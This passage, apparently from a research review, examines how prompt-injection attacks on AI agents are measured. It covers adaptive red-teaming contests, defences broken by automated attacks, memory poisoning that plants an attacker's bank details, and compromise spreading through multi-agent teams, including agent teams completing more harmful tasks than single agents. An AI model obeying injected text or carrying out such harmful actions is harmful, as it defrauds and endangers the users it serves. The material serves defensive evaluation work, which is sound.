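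For most models, however, testing tool outputs alone did not hide a large weakness. It understated a model's worse result by a median of 1.4 percentage points. The average was 9.1, mostly because of Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4. The more dangerous place was also fairly consistent across suites, and results from three suites correctly predicted it in the fourth about 77% of the time. A tester with a limited budget could therefore find it in a trial and concentrate testing there.

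Published results are seldom similar enough for a buyer to make such comparisons. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores but did not separate them by route or show the effect of repeated attempts, while Google's on Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models without giving absolute rates. Meta tested its protective filters on AgentDojo, where they reduced attack success from 17.6% to 1.75%. A buyer cannot use this result to rank Meta's product against Anthropic's, because it measures filters around a model and Anthropic's 2.0% comes from a different test with 15 attempts. The meaning of ASR varies even more in studies of several agents.

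### Threats that outlast a session

AgentDojo resets its simulated bank after each run, but a real invoice agent may keep its memory for months. A fake notice in January could lead the agent to save an attacker's bank details as a supplier's, and it would then pay the attacker when a genuine invoice arrives in March. A test that ended in January would count the attack as a failure because no money had been sent yet.

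*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers published up to April 2026 by the part of the agent they concern and by how long an attack takes: within one model call, within a session, across sessions, or through slow drift and dormant triggers. None of the ten benchmarks it compares tests attacks of the last two kinds. Chu argues that without such tests, nobody can measure whether defences against these slower attacks improve.

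Chu did all the sorting himself, and some of the boundaries are debatable. For example, Han describes one of the ten, Agent Security Bench, as including a memory-poisoning attack, whereas Chu places it entirely within single sessions. The survey also counts BackdoorLLM, a benchmark for hidden triggers in models, as research on dormant threats but leaves it out of the ten. The finding therefore applies only to those ten agent benchmarks, not to every test of dormant behaviour. b3, also outside the ten, has a snapshot with a poisoned memory entry. It tests how the model reacts to the entry, not whether an attacker could put it there.

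Researchers began to fill the gap within weeks. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) describes a test with four sessions. The agent reads the hostile instruction in the first, does harmless work in the second and third, and can act on the instruction in the fourth. The testers erase the conversation history between sessions, so the instruction can survive only in the agent's memory. Chu had recommended at least five changes of session between the attack and its effect, but this design has three.

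MPBench, in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), measures separately whether the agent stores the hostile text and whether it later retrieves it, so a developer can see where to intervene. If 30% of hostile emails got into the invoice agent's memory and 20% of those later caused a wrong payment, 6% of the emails would succeed as attacks, and the company could work on either stage. The experiments cover two agent programs but only one language model.

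*MemPoison* (2026) combines 100 basic situations with three levels of difficulty and three routes into an agent's memory, giving 900 families of cases. At the hardest level, the stored record does nothing until a later, natural-looking condition is met. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tests memory defences as well as attacks, and measures how much the defences reduce the agent's usefulness. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that hostile documents could plant false memories in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so the threat extends beyond experimental agents.

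These tests cover much of what was missing for attacks through memory, but they do little to fill the gap Chu found in his slowest category. He reserves that category for triggers hidden in a model's weights or training data and for behaviour that drifts without any hostile text. Under his rules, a dormant memory record counts as a cross-session attack instead.

Measures of delay within a single run help only a little. *CoDeL* (2026) counts the turns between the hostile text appearing and the agent first departing from its task. If the text appears at turn 4 and the agent departs from its task at turn 9, the delay is five turns. This method can't measure the delay of an attack that waits for the next session, because the run ends before the agent departs from its task.

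### What a repeatable test is good for

The best argument for a fixed test is that it stays the same while the product changes. Suppose the invoice agent's supplier installs a new model, and the number of successful attacks in the 144 banking cases rises from 9 to 31. The increase is a sign that something has gone wrong, even if the original 6.25% was not the real risk of fraud. The developers can rerun the cases to rule out chance, examine the new failures, and find out whether the model or a change in its instructions caused the increase. A design review would probably not reveal the difference, because the system diagram would be unchanged.

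Successive versions of a product can be compared in the same way. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives attack success rates on the Gray Swan test, after 15 attempts, of 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. OpenAI's rate hardly changed, at 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Variants within a product line can differ more than successive generations do, since Schneier lists 30.4% and 43.9% for the other two GPT-5.6 variants. That is useful to a buyer who had assumed all three were about equally safe, even if the figures don't predict losses in the buyer's own company.

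The Decoder also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were independent draws from a larger collection, the true attack success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. The benchmark would clearly show a rise to 10% in the next version, but it could not show an improvement because the score is already zero.

Fixed tests also become less useful over time because developers can tune a product to attacks they have seen. A defence that stops every one of those attacks may still fail against an attacker who adapts. Lakera withheld its strongest attacks partly for this reason, so outsiders cannot fully repeat its measurements. Debenedetti and colleagues instead built AgentDojo so that others could add tasks, attacks and defences. Researchers have used it to test designs ranging from simple filters to CaMeL, which restricts what an agent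 can do with untrusted data.

A company could extend it too, with a suite that contains its own supplier register, its clerk's approval step and the emails it receives. The results would be much more relevant to the invoice agent than those from the standard banking suite, but the company couldn't compare them with any other company's score.

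## Tests in which the attacker adapts

A company that adds its own emails to AgentDojo still tests its invoice agent with messages written in advance. A fraudster whose first email fails can reword it and send another. In an adaptive test the attacker can do the same, so the score depends on the attacker as well as the agent.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers use "adaptive" in two senses, both of which can apply to the same attacker. A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and plans around it, for instance by finding out which email filter the company uses. An iterative-adaptive attacker tries something, watches what the agent does and revises the attack.

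To interpret the result of such a test, a reader has to know what the attacker knew, what feedback they got, and how many attempts, how much skill and how much computing power they had. An attack success rate (ASR) of 2% is much stronger evidence of security after 200 informed attempts than after one blind attempt.

### The same agent, attacked by better attackers

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes early tests in which the attacker adapts. The tests used AgentDojo and an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to injection. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office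 tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time against the same agent. The new attacks also worked in the Slack, travel and banking suites, so their success was not limited to the office tasks.

CAISI also repeated its attacks, which raised the average success rate across five attacker goals from 57% for one attempt to 80% for 25. If every goal had a 57% chance on each independent attempt, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed, so some goals must have been much harder than others. The average also gave equal weight to sending a harmless email and to running a malicious program on the user's computer. Attempts to run the program often succeeded, and success would let an attacker go on to many other attacks.

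### Twelve defences that had looked strong

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), such claims usually rest on tests that use a fixed set of attacks, or general-purpose attack software not adapted to the defence.

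Nasr and colleagues chose the method they expected to work best against each defence. Their programs tried many wordings, scored the results and refined the most promising wordings. They allowed themselves a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether an attacker could defeat a defence at all, not what resources that would take.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Result of the automated attacks |
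|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% success |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training the model on known attacks | StruQ, Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate attack detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the defence |
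| | Data Sentinel | The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |

AgentDojo's stored attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Against MELON, an attacker with full details of the defence succeeded 95% of the time, more often than an attacker without them.

More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online contest. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, they collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because a case counted as a success if any one of them succeeded.

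RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, so ten of the twelve defences are relevant to prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues also warn against ranking the defences by these numbers. They tested each one largely as its inventors had, so the tasks and attacks varied, and PIGuard's 71% does not make it the best of the twelve. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. None of the twelve limits what the agent is permitted to do, so the results are not evidence against the invoice agent's supplier register.

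### Public competitions

The security firm Gray Swan recruits attackers on a larger scale by offering prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes and made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built on 22 models, in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once in every scenario.

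Dividing successes by attempts gives 3.4%, but the paper reports an average attack success rate (ASR) of 12.7% because it counts successes per user session. That average combines indirect injections, at 27.1%, with attacks typed directly into the chat, at 5.7%.

A follow-up contest tested only indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

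In most scenarios the attacker also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing what had happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also met the conditions for the final answer, so the score was 8.5%. The 16% figure would matter more to a company whose invoice agent had paid a fraudster.

The organisers gave the models random aliases to spread the attackers' effort evenly, and most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. The number of attempts still varied between models. Opus 4.5, for example, faced about 12,000 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 19,600. A few skilled contestants also had a disproportionate influence on the results.

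Dziemian and colleagues call their attack success rates an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, but that seems too strong. Their reason is that contestants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers seldom have that much information, but the rates are averages over all contestants, and beginners' failures lower them. An expert with the same information could do better than the average.

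### Attacks that work on other models

After the contest, the organisers ran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two more. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 44% to 81% of tries on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also notes this one-way pattern, which had appeared in the 2025 contest. An attacker targeting companies that use weaker models might therefore do best to practise on the strongest model available. Contestants who adapted a winning attack from one model to the next may have made transfer look easier than it is. But many attacks failed when the organisers repeated them on the model they had originally beaten, so a single failed transfer doesn't prove that a model is resistant.

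The organisers of both contests also turned the winning attacks into benchmarks. The 2025 contest produced ART, a set of 4,700 attacks. In mid-2025, models failed in 20% to 60% of the scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most failed in nearly all of them with ten. By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting ART because several generations of its models had scored at or near the maximum. Storing the attacks from an adaptive contest turns it into a fixed test, which, like other fixed tests, becomes less useful as models improve.

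### What developers report about their own models

A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and risks. The card that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 covers both stored and adaptive attacks, and press accounts mostly repeated the stored-attack figures of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15. Contestants in a later Gray Swan competition had written the stored attacks for 28 new scenarios, and the testers selected 1,130 that worked on many models. The results show how Opus 5 handles strong known attacks, but nobody revised an attack after seeing it fail against Opus 5.

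If the 15 attempts were independent, a 0.2% chance on each would give a success rate of about 3.0%. The measured 2.0% is lower, and rounding in the 0.2% does not quite explain the gap. The difference grows with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates on another Gray Swan test of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If those attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% for ten and 99% for 100. Repeated attempts clearly help an attacker, but in some scenarios they continue to fail.

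For its adaptive coding test of Opus 5, Anthropic used Shade, an attack tool from Gray Swan that improves its attacks by trial and error. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the scenarios. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, that number would have been about 27. Shade had refined its attacks against earlier models in the same scenarios, so even this attacker had not fully adapted to Opus 5.

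When the agent operated a computer through its screen, all the successful attacks fell in one of the 14 scenarios. The overall attack success rate was 0.54%, or about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, but the rate in that one scenario was about 7.5%. Whether a buyer should worry depends on which scenario resembles the buyer's own agent, so the overall rate is not enough to judge by.

Comparing three Claude models shows how much the choice of test matters. The first row below gives the chance that at least one of 15 stored attacks succeeds. The other rows give the share of all attempts that succeeded. The models reasoned at length before answering and had no extra safeguards.

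| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks, 15 attempts | 2.0% | 2.6% | 5.9% |
| Adaptive, coding | 0.56% | 0.45% | 0.31% |
| Adaptive, computer use | 0.54% | 0.82% | 2.25% |
| Adaptive, web browser | 3.70% | 29.7% | 0.93% |

Sonnet 5 is the weakest of the three against stored attacks and the strongest in coding and in the browser. The differences in coding are small, but Mythos 5 does noticeably worse than Sonnet 5 in the browser. Someone choosing a browser agent by the first row would have preferred Mythos 5 to Sonnet 5.

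In the browser test, professional red-teamers' attacks succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios against Opus 5 alone, with ten attempts at each. None succeeded when Anthropic turned on its strongest safeguards, which check incoming content and block dangerous actions. Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as permissive towards attackers, since real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up and risk detection with each attempt. It was still preparing a bounty programme in which outsiders would attack Opus 5 directly.

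Figures from different developers are even harder to reconcile. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's own average ASRs for indirect attacks on its three GPT-5.6 models: 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. In Anthropic's test with 15 stored attacks, the same models scored 20.0%, 30.4% and 43.9%. The levels differ partly because of the number of attempts, but the ranking is also reversed, with Luna, the most resistant model in OpenAI's figures, coming last in Anthropic's. Both sets of figures may be correct for the attacks used.

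Developers also differ in how much of their agents' activity they test. VentureBeat compared documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported prompt injection results for four kinds of agent use, while OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks arriving through connected services.

### Thousands of attacks, few ideas

Developers also train agents to resist the attacks that red-teamers find. He et al. tested whether a larger collection of attacks produces a better defence, using two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

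They trained copies of the model on each collection and attacked them in three new ways, two of which allowed about 250 attempts per task. They did the same with a second model, Llama-8B, and used two training methods for each model. Reinforcement learning rewards the agent for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker, while the other method trains it to imitate correct behaviour. The table shows how many of the 40 test tasks the most successful of the three attacks worked on.

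| Model and training method | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 | 11 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 5 | 6 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 10 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 8 | 6 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. This is thin evidence, because three of the four differences amount to one or two tasks. Even the largest difference, eight tasks, would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two sets of results were independent. On Llama-8B, the collections were almost the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks, so those results can hardly show the effect of a larger one. The test tasks were also atypical, because the researchers chose 40 on which simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected Qwen3-4B, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red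 team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

The study gives good reason to doubt that 7,132 successful attacks represent 7,132 different weaknesses. A language model described how each attack worked, and He and colleagues grouped the descriptions into recurring techniques. Another model then judged how well those techniques accounted for attacks outside the collection. For both tools, this coverage stopped growing early in training, while the number of successful attacks kept rising. The tools appear to have found a few ideas that worked and reworded them. Nobody has checked the automatic judge against human opinion, and the researchers do not claim that repetition explains the whole difference between the defences.

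The number of successful attacks in the public competitions also doesn't show how many separate faults a developer would have to fix. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but an attack with one word changed still counted as new. One contestant wrote a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The 8,648 successes are still a reasonable basis for an ASR.

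He and colleagues built their own attack tool, which earns an extra reward for techniques it has not used before. Stored attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against agents trained on the tool's attacks. Attackers with about 250 attempts still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. They used only a small model to write their attacks, so a better-funded attacker might do better.

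### Making the attacker's effort comparable

Adaptive tests better show how an agent would fare against a determined attacker. CAISI's 11% and 81% came from the same model, and *The Attacker Moves Second* found similar jumps for defences that had passed tests with stored attacks. A low score on stored attacks is therefore weak evidence of security on its own. But if one company's red-teamers spent a week on an agent and another's spent a month, the difference between their scores may reflect only the extra three weeks.

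The simplest remedy is to report the attacker's budget with the score. ART makes a start by giving results at one, ten and 100 attempts, and Anthropic by giving both the share of attempts that succeed and the number of scenarios broken. It would also help to state which of the three levels of access described by Nasr and colleagues the attacker had: access to the inside of the model, only to its scores for possible outputs, or only to the final text. For the invoice agent, a useful statement might be that attackers who knew the filter, saw every reply and had 200 attempts per scenario redirected a payment in three of 40 scenarios. Help Net Security advises buyers to ask for the number of distinct techniques tested and for the share of ordinary work the protected agent still completes.

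A stricter approach would give every agent the same attacker, such as one automated tool with fixed settings. This would make the attack effort equal and the test easy to repeat, but the scores would measure resistance only to that tool, and developers could train against it. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues warn against treating automated attacks as a target, and recommend that human attackers receive full details of the defence.

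Recurring contests equalise attackers' effort less precisely but bring in new ideas. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, whose own model is taking part, lists Gray Swan rounds in late 2025, early 2026, April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents in the software customers use, which should be closer to a real deployment than simulated tools.

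New scenarios and new contestants make it hard to compare one round with the next. If the attack success rate falls from 3% to 1%, the models may have improved or the scenarios may have become harder for attackers. Organisers could find out which by entering a few old models in every round under new aliases. If contestants beat last year's model as often as before but beat this year's model less often, the newer model is probably more secure.

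## Measuring the security of systems with several agents

Gray Swan's contestants attacked one agent at a time. Suppose the company replaces its invoice agent with a team of four: a reader that opens the email, a matcher that finds the invoice in the database, a checker that compares the two, and a payer that sends the money. The four form a multi-agent system because they affect one another through messages, shared memory or the tasks they hand over. The company could test each agent separately and still know little about the team's security.

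### What separate tests miss

The reader cannot pay anyone, so a test of the reader alone would record no theft even if the reader believed a forged notice. The payer never opens email, so a test of the payer alone might include no forged notices. When the two work together, the reader may summarise the notice as a change of bank details, and the payer may accept the summary because it comes from another agent in the team. If the agents share a memory, false details that one agent saves can mislead the others. A stranger who emails the team has no right to order a payment, but the checker does, so the stranger's request looks legitimate once the checker repeats it.

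Dividing a task can also change whether a model refuses it. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 100 harmful tasks to carry out in a web browser. A single agent completed 10% of them. When a coordinator divided the work between two specialists with different browser tools, the team completed 38%. The single agent refused 75% of the tasks, while the coordinator refused 40% at the planning stage and the specialists stopped only another 2%.

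The attacker in this experiment is the user who gives the order, so the 38% is not a success rate for prompt injection. The result does show that a single agent's refusal rate may not apply to a team of agents running on the same model.

### How a compromise spreads

Sharma and colleagues describe an attack they call agent cascading injection, in which hostile text reaches one agent, whose messages then carry the attack to others. An agent counts as compromised if it enters an unsafe state or one the attacker controls, for instance by taking an unauthorised action.

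They represent the system as a trust graph. Each agent is a point, and an arrow runs from agent i to agent j if j accepts i's output. Each arrow has a pass-on probability p(i,j), which is the chance that j fails to reject hostile input from i. If several compromised agents send messages to j, the chance that j becomes compromised is

P(j) = 1 − Π (1 − p(i,j)),

where the product covers every compromised agent i that j trusts. With two such agents and a pass-on probability of 0.5 for each, P(j) is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%.

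The blast radius is the number of agents that end up compromised, including the first. The chain length is the number of hops from the first agent to the furthest one affected.

Suppose a hostile email has already compromised the reader, and every pass-on probability is 0.5. If the four agents work in a chain, the attack reaches the matcher with probability 0.5, the checker with 0.25 and the payer with 0.125. The expected blast radius is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875. If the reader sends its output directly to the other three, the attack reaches each of them with probability 0.5, and the expected blast radius is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5.

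The agents are equally easy to fool in both arrangements, but the direct arrangement is less secure. The agent that makes payments matters most to the company, and its chance of being compromised is 50% in the direct arrangement, compared with 12.5% in the chain.

Measuring chain length would not reveal this, because the expected length is 0.875 hops in both arrangements. In the chain, it is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125. In the direct arrangement, the attack travels one hop unless all three agents resist it, so the expected length is 1 − 0.5³.

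Sharma and colleagues also define an amplification factor, the average number of new agents that each compromised agent infects. They compare it with the reproduction number of a disease, and say that an attack can snowball if the factor is above 1. The comparison works only for the early part of an attack. If an attack starts with one compromised agent and ends with B, then B − 1 of them were infected by another agent, so the average over the whole attack is (B − 1)/B, which is below 1 even if every agent was compromised. A benchmark would therefore have to measure the factor over the first few hops.

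### Agents that share a model

The formula, which Sharma and colleagues call idealised, assumes that each agent resists attacks independently of the others. Suppose instead that the matcher, checker and payer all run on one model and always react to a hostile message in the same way. Then the half of hostile messages that fool one agent also fool the other two.

The attack then compromises the whole team half the time and only the reader the other half. The expected blast radius is 2.5 agents in both arrangements, so the chain no longer has an advantage. The chance that all four agents are compromised rises from 12.5% to 50%. Real agents probably fall between these extremes, because they have different instructions and the wording of the attack may change as it passes between them.

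Shared weaknesses are especially dangerous when one agent checks another. Sharma and colleagues warn that an attacker could lead one agent to take a harmful action and another to approve it. Suppose an agent that makes payments and the agent that checks them each fail half the time. Both fail together 25% of the time if their failures are independent, but 50% of the time if they share the same weakness. *SoK*, a review of 197 works on multi-agent security (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), adds that when agents make group decisions, those that share a model, instructions or sources may agree without providing independent evidence. A tester should therefore count how often the two agents fail together rather than multiply their separate failure rates.

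The pass-on probability also depends on each agent's role. An, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ACIArena*, tried one attack on systems with the same connections but different roles. It succeeded almost every time with some roles and largely failed with others. An agent that summarises a message may also drop a hostile instruction, or reword it so that the next filter misses it. Testers would have to measure the probabilities for each connection and each kind of attack, because a diagram of the system doesn't show them.

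Even with accurate probabilities, blast radius gives every agent equal weight, but the company would rather have the reader, matcher and checker all compromised than the payer alone. Some failures involve no compromised agent. Yang and colleagues describe attacks split into harmless-looking fragments, like those in StepJack, and an analyst who counts compromised agents could miss such an attack.

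### Four proposed scenarios and a benchmark with results

Sharma and colleagues outline four scenarios for their benchmark.

| Scenario | What goes wrong | What the testers would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of delegation | Agents write a research proposal using data from a compromised database | Share of agents compromised, number of hops, accuracy of the proposal |
| Peer review | A compromised agent supplies a false chart to an agent that combines the evidence | Bad content accepted, good content rejected, time to detection |
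| Access escalation | A coding agent adds a harmful command to a program, and a reviewing agent approves it | Whether the command ran, and whether the system flagged or logged it |
| Misinformation | False symptom data lead to a wrong diagnosis, patient report and treatment plan | Number of agents that repeat the error, and how long it persists |

Sharma and colleagues proposed this benchmark but did not run it, so there are no success rates for the four scenarios, and some would need work before they are run. The third is meant to test whether an agent with few privileges can make a more privileged one do harm, but in the example the attacker has compromised the privileged coding agent, so the test mostly measures the reviewer. In the fourth, the agent that writes the patient report has no access to the patient's data and cannot check the diagnosis, so a failure would reflect the permissions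 more than the model.

*ACIArena* tests the same kind of attack and does have results. It contains 1,356 cases and covers six existing multi-agent systems, with one malicious agent at a time. On coding tasks with GPT-4o-mini, attempts to make the system do something other than its task succeeded in 100% of cases against MetaGPT and 20% against CAMEL. But without an attack, CAMEL solved only 14% of the coding tasks, compared with 51% for MetaGPT. An and colleagues attribute CAMEL's apparent security to its failure to carry out the injected instructions.

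One defence repeats the user's task to keep the agents on it. In tests on MetaGPT, it reduced the success rate of attacks that disrupt coding tasks from 80% to zero, but increased that of data-theft attacks from 60% to 72%. Data-theft attacks often hide their goal inside the legitimate task, so repeating the task can reinforce the attack. A company that tested only for disruption would have adopted the defence without noticing the increase in data theft.

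*ACIArena* bases its attack success rate (ASR) on the system's final response. It also reports an index of how well attacks spread, which averages the success rates for each position the malicious agent can occupy and gives more weight to positions further from the final response. An attack that compromised three agents but failed at the last one would not raise this index, so *ACIArena* does not measure blast radius. The three models it tests are also old, and the most capable is GPT-4o.

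### What 44 evaluations measured

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues examined how researchers evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Of the 197 works they reviewed, 44 were mainly evaluations. The team recorded what each evaluation attacked, measured and compared.

Twenty-one of the 44 tested for effects that can also occur with a single agent, but only six of these ran a single-agent comparison. The other 15 show that an attack worked against a team, but not whether using a team made any difference, so they are weaker evidence about multi-agent risk. Suppose forged notices succeed in 30% of runs against the four-agent invoice team. If they also succeed in 30% of runs against one agent with the same model and tools, dividing the work did not change the risk. A single-agent rate of 5% would mean the team's design increased the risk, and a rate of 60% would mean the design reduced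 it.

Yang and colleagues recommend running the same attack on a matched single agent where that makes sense. It does not make sense for collusion, for example, which needs at least two agents. In such cases they advise keeping the group and changing the relationship under study, for instance by removing one channel between two agents. Of 36 works that tested effects with no meaningful single-agent version, 12 made such a comparison. The groups of 21 and 36 overlap because some works tested several effects.

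Thirteen works calculated an ASR themselves, but their rates cannot be compared directly because they counted different units and defined success differently. The figures below use the four-agent example to show how much the unit matters. They all describe the same agents, with independent pass-on probabilities of 0.5 and a reader that is already compromised.

| What the rate counts | Chain | Reader feeds the other three |
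|---|---|---|
| Hostile messages that compromise the agent receiving them | 50% | 50% |
| Compromised agents, including the reader | 46.9% | 62.5% |
| Compromised agents, excluding the reader | 29.2% | 50% |
| Runs in which the attack spreads beyond the reader | 50% | 87.5% |
| Runs in which the attack compromises the payer | 12.5% | 50% |

A paper could call any of these an ASR. A reader who compared 12.5% from one paper with 50% from another might conclude that one system was four times as secure, when the papers had only counted different things in the same chain. Yang and colleagues ask researchers to name the unit, as in "per-message ASR" or "per-run ASR", and to define exactly what counts as a success. Readers often cannot convert one rate into another, because only 18 of the 44 works state the exact number of agents.

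They also want separate results for each stage of an attack, because an ASR of zero for fraudulent payments does not show whether the reader rejected every forged notice or let some through for the payer to stop.

Twenty works examined full records of what the agents did, but these records do not show which event caused which. Only one, Agent-BOM, reported an explicit graph of the dependencies. Yang and colleagues recommend drawing such a graph from the first hostile input to the final harm, then repeating the run with one step changed. For example, the company could replace the reader's summary with an accurate one and check whether the fraudulent payment still goes out.

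Forty-two of the 44 evaluations fixed which agents were in the system before the run began. The other two let agents create new agents, but under a single administrator. The tests therefore leave out attacks on how agents join, gain trust and lose access. For example, they don't test whether a supplier that connects its own agent to the invoice team could keep that access after its contract ends.

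Changes in membership can also undermine a safeguard that depends on the proportion of faulty members. Classical methods for reaching agreement despite faulty members generally require that fewer than a third are faulty. Two malicious agents out of seven are within this limit, but if each adds one malicious helper, four of nine agents are malicious and the guarantee no longer applies. The proposed remedy is to test agents run by different organisations, with persistent memory and outside services, from the moment an agent joins until someone removes it.

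### Which faults newer tests repair

Hagag and colleagues, whose study is not one of the 44 evaluations, make the comparison that most of the 21 works lack. They test a single agent and several kinds of team on the same tasks with the same scoring rules, and record whether the system refused during planning, refused later, did part of the harm or completed it. These are some of the results for GPT-4o, with a coordinator in every team.

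| Design | Harmful browser tasks completed | Ordinary browser tasks completed | Harmful coding tasks completed | Ordinary coding tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 92.9% | 9.4% | 58.0% |
| Executor that returns control after each step | 3.0% | 92.9% | 25.0% | 70.0% |
| Two specialists | 38.0% | 95.2% | 25.6% | 42.0% |
| Four specialists | 31.0% | 97.6% | 17.5% | 48.0% |

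Returning control to the coordinator after every step gave the lowest rate of completed harm in the browser, but one of the highest in coding. The browser improvement over the single agent was seven tasks in 100 and may partly be chance. The increase in coding, from about 15 of 160 tasks to 40, is much less likely to be chance. A company therefore could not assume that a design chosen for its safety in the browser would also be safe for coding.

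The researchers also tested desktop control, but the teams completed none of the 50 ordinary tasks and the single agent completed one, so the low rates of harm there are little evidence of security.

*DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, September 2026) tests agents on 35 tasks involving matters such as customer records, refunds and marketing emails. The agent either works alone or also talks to a simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, who can influence what happens. Across 14 models, the reported attack success rate (ASR) was 26.9% when the agent worked alone and 41.1% with the user.

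The increase varies greatly between models. GPT-5 went from 25.7% to 64.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 only from 5.0% to 8.6%, and Qwen3.5-Plus improved slightly. GPT-5 and its two smaller versions account for about two thirds of the total increase. The other 11 models had an average increase of six percentage points. The researchers ran the GPT-5 models with the least reasoning the service allowed, which may have contributed, but they did not test this separately.

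The kind of task also matters. In the marketing tasks, where an attacker tries to get a phishing campaign sent, the ASR rose from 2.2% to 61.5%. In tasks with a hostile message already in the mailbox, it fell slightly, from 61.0% to 57.9%, so testing the agent alone gave nearly the same result.

*DUMA-Bench* only partly supplies the missing comparison. It runs the same scenarios with and without an active participant, but that participant is a simulated user. Hostile "collaborators" appear as notes that the agent reads, not as other agents that respond. The settings also differ in several ways, including conversation length (a median of 16 messages instead of eight), so Aleksandrov and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the whole setting rather than to any single part.

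Its ASR has a clear unit, one trial of one task, but a loose definition of success: an attack counts as successful if the agent fails at least one of the task's checks. The 35 tasks include harmless ones, such as a refund for a customer who has proved their identity, and the checks can cover required actions as well as forbidden ones. A mishandled legitimate request may therefore count as a successful attack. The number of trials also seems inconsistent, since fourteen models, 35 tasks and five runs should give 2,450 trials per setting, but the paper reports 1,960.

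The comparison is still useful to a company whose agent will talk to customers, since testing the agent alone could make it look much safer than it is. Hagag and colleagues' method is a better starting point for the four-agent invoice team, with forged notices replacing the harmful orders from the user. The company would have to add its own tests of agents joining and leaving, because neither study adds or removes agents during a run.

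## Threat modelling and the studies of how well it works

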